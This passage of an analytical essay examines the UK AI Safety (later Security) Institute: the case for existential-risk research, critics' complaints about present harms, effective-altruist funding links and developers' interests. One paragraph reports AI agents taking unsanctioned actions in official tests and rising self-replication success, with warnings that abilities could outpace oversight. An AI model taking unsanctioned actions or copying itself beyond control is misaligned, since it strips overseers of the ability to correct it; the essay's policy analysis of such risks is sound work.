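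The government called an AI catastrophe "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" but concluded that it needed research no matter how likely it was. The Government Office for Science thought there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat, though many experts considered one highly unlikely. In her foreword to the founding paper, Michelle Donelan quoted the line "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously" from I.J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

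The trouble with this reasoning is that there are many disasters governments can't rule out, and they can't pay to study them all. The value of research depends heavily on the odds, as a rough calculation shows. Britain's economy produces about £2.7 trillion a year. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that cost one year's output, the expected loss would be £2.7 billion, and research that reduced the chance by a hundredth would be worth £27 million. If the chance were 1 in a million, the same research would be worth £27,000. Nobody knew which figure was closer. The experts whom the Government Office for Science consulted disagreed even about when AI might match people at most tasks, with estimates ranging from 2025 to 2070 to never.

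Supporters of early research could reply that the methods take years to develop, so a government can't get them quickly once it needs them. The first few researchers also cost little compared with most public programmes. This is a good argument for some spending, but it doesn't establish how much.

The evidence has since become stronger. In 2023 the government wrote that AI agents often got stuck in loops and that no system could survive and copy itself unaided. The institute reported that models' success rate on its tests of self-replication skills rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. In July 2026 AI agents took unsanctioned actions during official tests, and that November the institute's directors warned the prime minister that AI's abilities could outpace human oversight. Several of the abilities an AI system would need to escape human control are no longer hypothetical, though none of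 this shows that a system could escape permanently.

### The harms already happening

On 30 October 2023, two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to Rishi Sunak that called the event "a missed opportunity". The campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter with the TUC, the British trade union federation. The Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* lists Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the Firefox developer Mozilla among the signatories. They complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that a few large companies were trying to shape the rules.

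Abby Burke of Open Rights Group said that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias on a massive scale. Kate Bell of the TUC said that AI was already influencing who was hired and fired. The Star's *Cutting-edge AI raises fears about risks to humanity* (2023) mentioned a British algorithm that had botched school exam results. In 2020, after the government cancelled exams because of Covid, England's exam regulator used a statistical formula to set grades. The formula lowered nearly 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had recommended, and the government abandoned it within days. It was far simpler than any frontier model, so an institute that tested only the most advanced AI would not have examined it.

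In its defence, the government said that it had consulted widely and that other bodies already dealt with present harms. Its *AI Safety Summit summary of pre-summit engagement* reported contact with hundreds of individuals, businesses and other organisations. Donelan argued that nobody had yet done in-depth work solely on frontier AI. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Safety Summit* disputed this, pointing to well-funded organisations, often linked to technology companies, that already worked on catastrophic risks. Matthew Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, acknowledged the complaints about the narrow guest list but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

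The institute's founding scope partly addressed the letter's concerns. The UK government made societal impacts one of the four areas for early evaluations, covering psychological harm, privacy, discrimination and effects on democracy. In the discussion paper, it described bias as a kind of "alignment problem", because a biased system behaves in ways its developers did not intend. On this view, the same researchers might study a chatbot that discriminates and one that deceives its operators. But the letter was also about who should have a say, and including these research topics did not give trade unions a say.

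The choice of topics was also partly political, since researchers had not settled on a definition of AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes a field with no consensus on which research topics belong to it.

Ministers narrowed the scope in February 2025, when they renamed the body the AI Security Institute. They announced that it would not focus on freedom of speech or on bias, which had been on the official list fifteen months earlier. They also said it would set up a team with the Home Office to study the criminal use of AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri now describe the institute's remit as security research.

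The institute continued to study other current effects of AI on ordinary people. In December 2025 its members and their colleagues published experiments in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants in Britain, on how well chatbots change people's political opinions. The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The institute also reported that about a third of the people it surveyed had used AI for emotional support or company. But ministers dropped the part of this research that mattered most to people treated unfairly by an employer's or a council's software, and left it to existing regulators. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch argued for studying long-term risks but objected to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus.

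### Funders, networks and advice

In September 2023, Politico reported that people connected with effective altruism had helped to push extreme risks up the British agenda. Effective altruism is a movement about how to do the most good with one's money and time, and some of its members regard advanced AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Politico noted that the March white paper had treated existential risk only briefly, as a high-impact but low-probability risk. By the autumn, Sunak was talking about it in speeches.

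Politico's strongest evidence was that donors linked to the movement had funded three of the Taskforce's first four partner organisations. The Center for AI Safety had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The parent organisation of ARC Evals had received about $6 million from three such donors, though it had promised to return $1.25 million after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Collective Intelligence Project had also started with money from FTX's foundation. David Krueger, who helped to plan the Taskforce's research, had a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy.

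There were personal links as well. Matt Clifford had encouraged people at an effective altruism conference in June to look for jobs or secondments in government. Jess Whittlestone, by then at the think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was arranging to work for DSIT one day a week. She had also co-written the case for regulating frontier AI with Markus Anderljung and others, and her organisation had presented it to Sunak's AI advisers in Downing Street.

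Several of those involved disputed Politico's interpretation. A government spokesperson denied that the movement had the influence Politico described and said Clifford was not part of its core. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy said people in the movement had warned about AI before the leading companies existed, and that many of the foundation's grantees supported strong regulation against the industry's wishes. Whittlestone said she also worried about companies dominating the discussion and had been asking for more independent experts at the summit. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience said it worked on both near-term and long-term risks. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, doubted that the lobbying had improved and thought events had made ministers more receptive.

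The article shows that people from this network advised the government and that several found work with the Taskforce, but not that they controlled policy. The clearest evidence against control is that the government did not adopt licensing for frontier models, even though Sunak's advisers heard the case for it in Downing Street. The article also describes effective altruists as broadly wanting superintelligent AI at all costs, which is hard to reconcile with its account of their links to campaigners who wanted to slow AI down.

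Advice can still matter a great deal when few people can give it. In 2023 only a handful of organisations outside the companies could test a model for autonomy, and many of them relied on the same donors. A government that wanted such tests had little choice but to hire from this group, whose members were likely to agree about which risks to prioritise. Narayanan and Kapoor made a related criticism, that much of the evidence on language models and biological weapons had come from groups with a small number of effective altruist funders. This is a good reason to have people with other sources of funding check the evidence, though it doesn't make the evidence wrong.

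A similar network existed in the United States. Bordelon (2023), in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. He wrote that they were already involved in negotiations over new AI laws.

### Whether the framing suited the developers

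Some critics thought the emphasis on future dangers helped the largest AI companies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Sunak's argument against rushing to regulate resembled what American companies were saying. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute argued in Politico that talk of frontier models gave governments a reason to invite the companies that build them. Deepak P noted in *AI Safety* (2024) that governments and corporations dominated what he called the hype around AI safety.

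Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the companies' chief executives in May 2023. An official note of the meeting, quoted in *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, a post on an effective altruism forum, listed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats". The Government Office for Science was sceptical of the companies, warning that many experts who predicted the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence had a commercial interest in it, and that a reputation for powerful models helped companies attract investors.

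But a focus on frontier risk can also burden developers. The EU's AI Act singles out the largest models too, and uses that focus to justify inspections and fines. In Britain, the companies benefited mainly from the lack of legal duties, which came more from the government's older preference for light regulation than from its view of extreme risk. Companies that built smaller or more open models gained much less, as Brooks's complaints to the Lords show.

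The framing partly matched the companies' interests. The developers gained a respected partner that could not punish them, but they also accepted a tester that might publicly embarrass them. Their support doesn't prove that they shaped the policy, but they were not neutral advisers, however sincere their warnings were.

### How the beliefs became choices

The government's view of frontier models determined which companies it asked for access. In June 2023 it secured promises of access from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The three companies did not include Stability AI, a London company with widely used open models. The institute's remit allowed it to test open models, but its early negotiations were with companies that kept their best models closed.

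The Taskforce saw its job as examining models, so it recruited machine-learning researchers first. Apart from a few specialists such as Rumman Chowdhury, it put off appointing people who understood how employers, schools or councils use AI. Hogarth defended this as a question of whom to recruit first. As a result, the institute began with far more skill in testing models than in tracking what people did with the models' answers.

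The government created a permanent team partly because it expected AI to develop in surprising ways. Ministers promised the institute funding until the end of the decade so that it could examine each new generation of models. If they had expected AI to change slowly, they could have commissioned a single report instead.

National security concerns shaped the institute's advisory board, which included the director of GCHQ, and its approach to publication. When the institute released its first test results in May 2024, it did not name the five models it had tested, so a hospital choosing a chatbot could not tell from the results which model had the weakest safeguards. Security probably wasn't the only reason for withholding the names, since doing so also protected the companies the institute relied on for access.

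Concern about loss of control had the clearest effect on the choice of partners. ARC Evals and Apollo Research both worked on this risk. Of the eleven partners that Hogarth listed before the summit, only the Collective Intelligence Project worked mainly on AI's effects on society.
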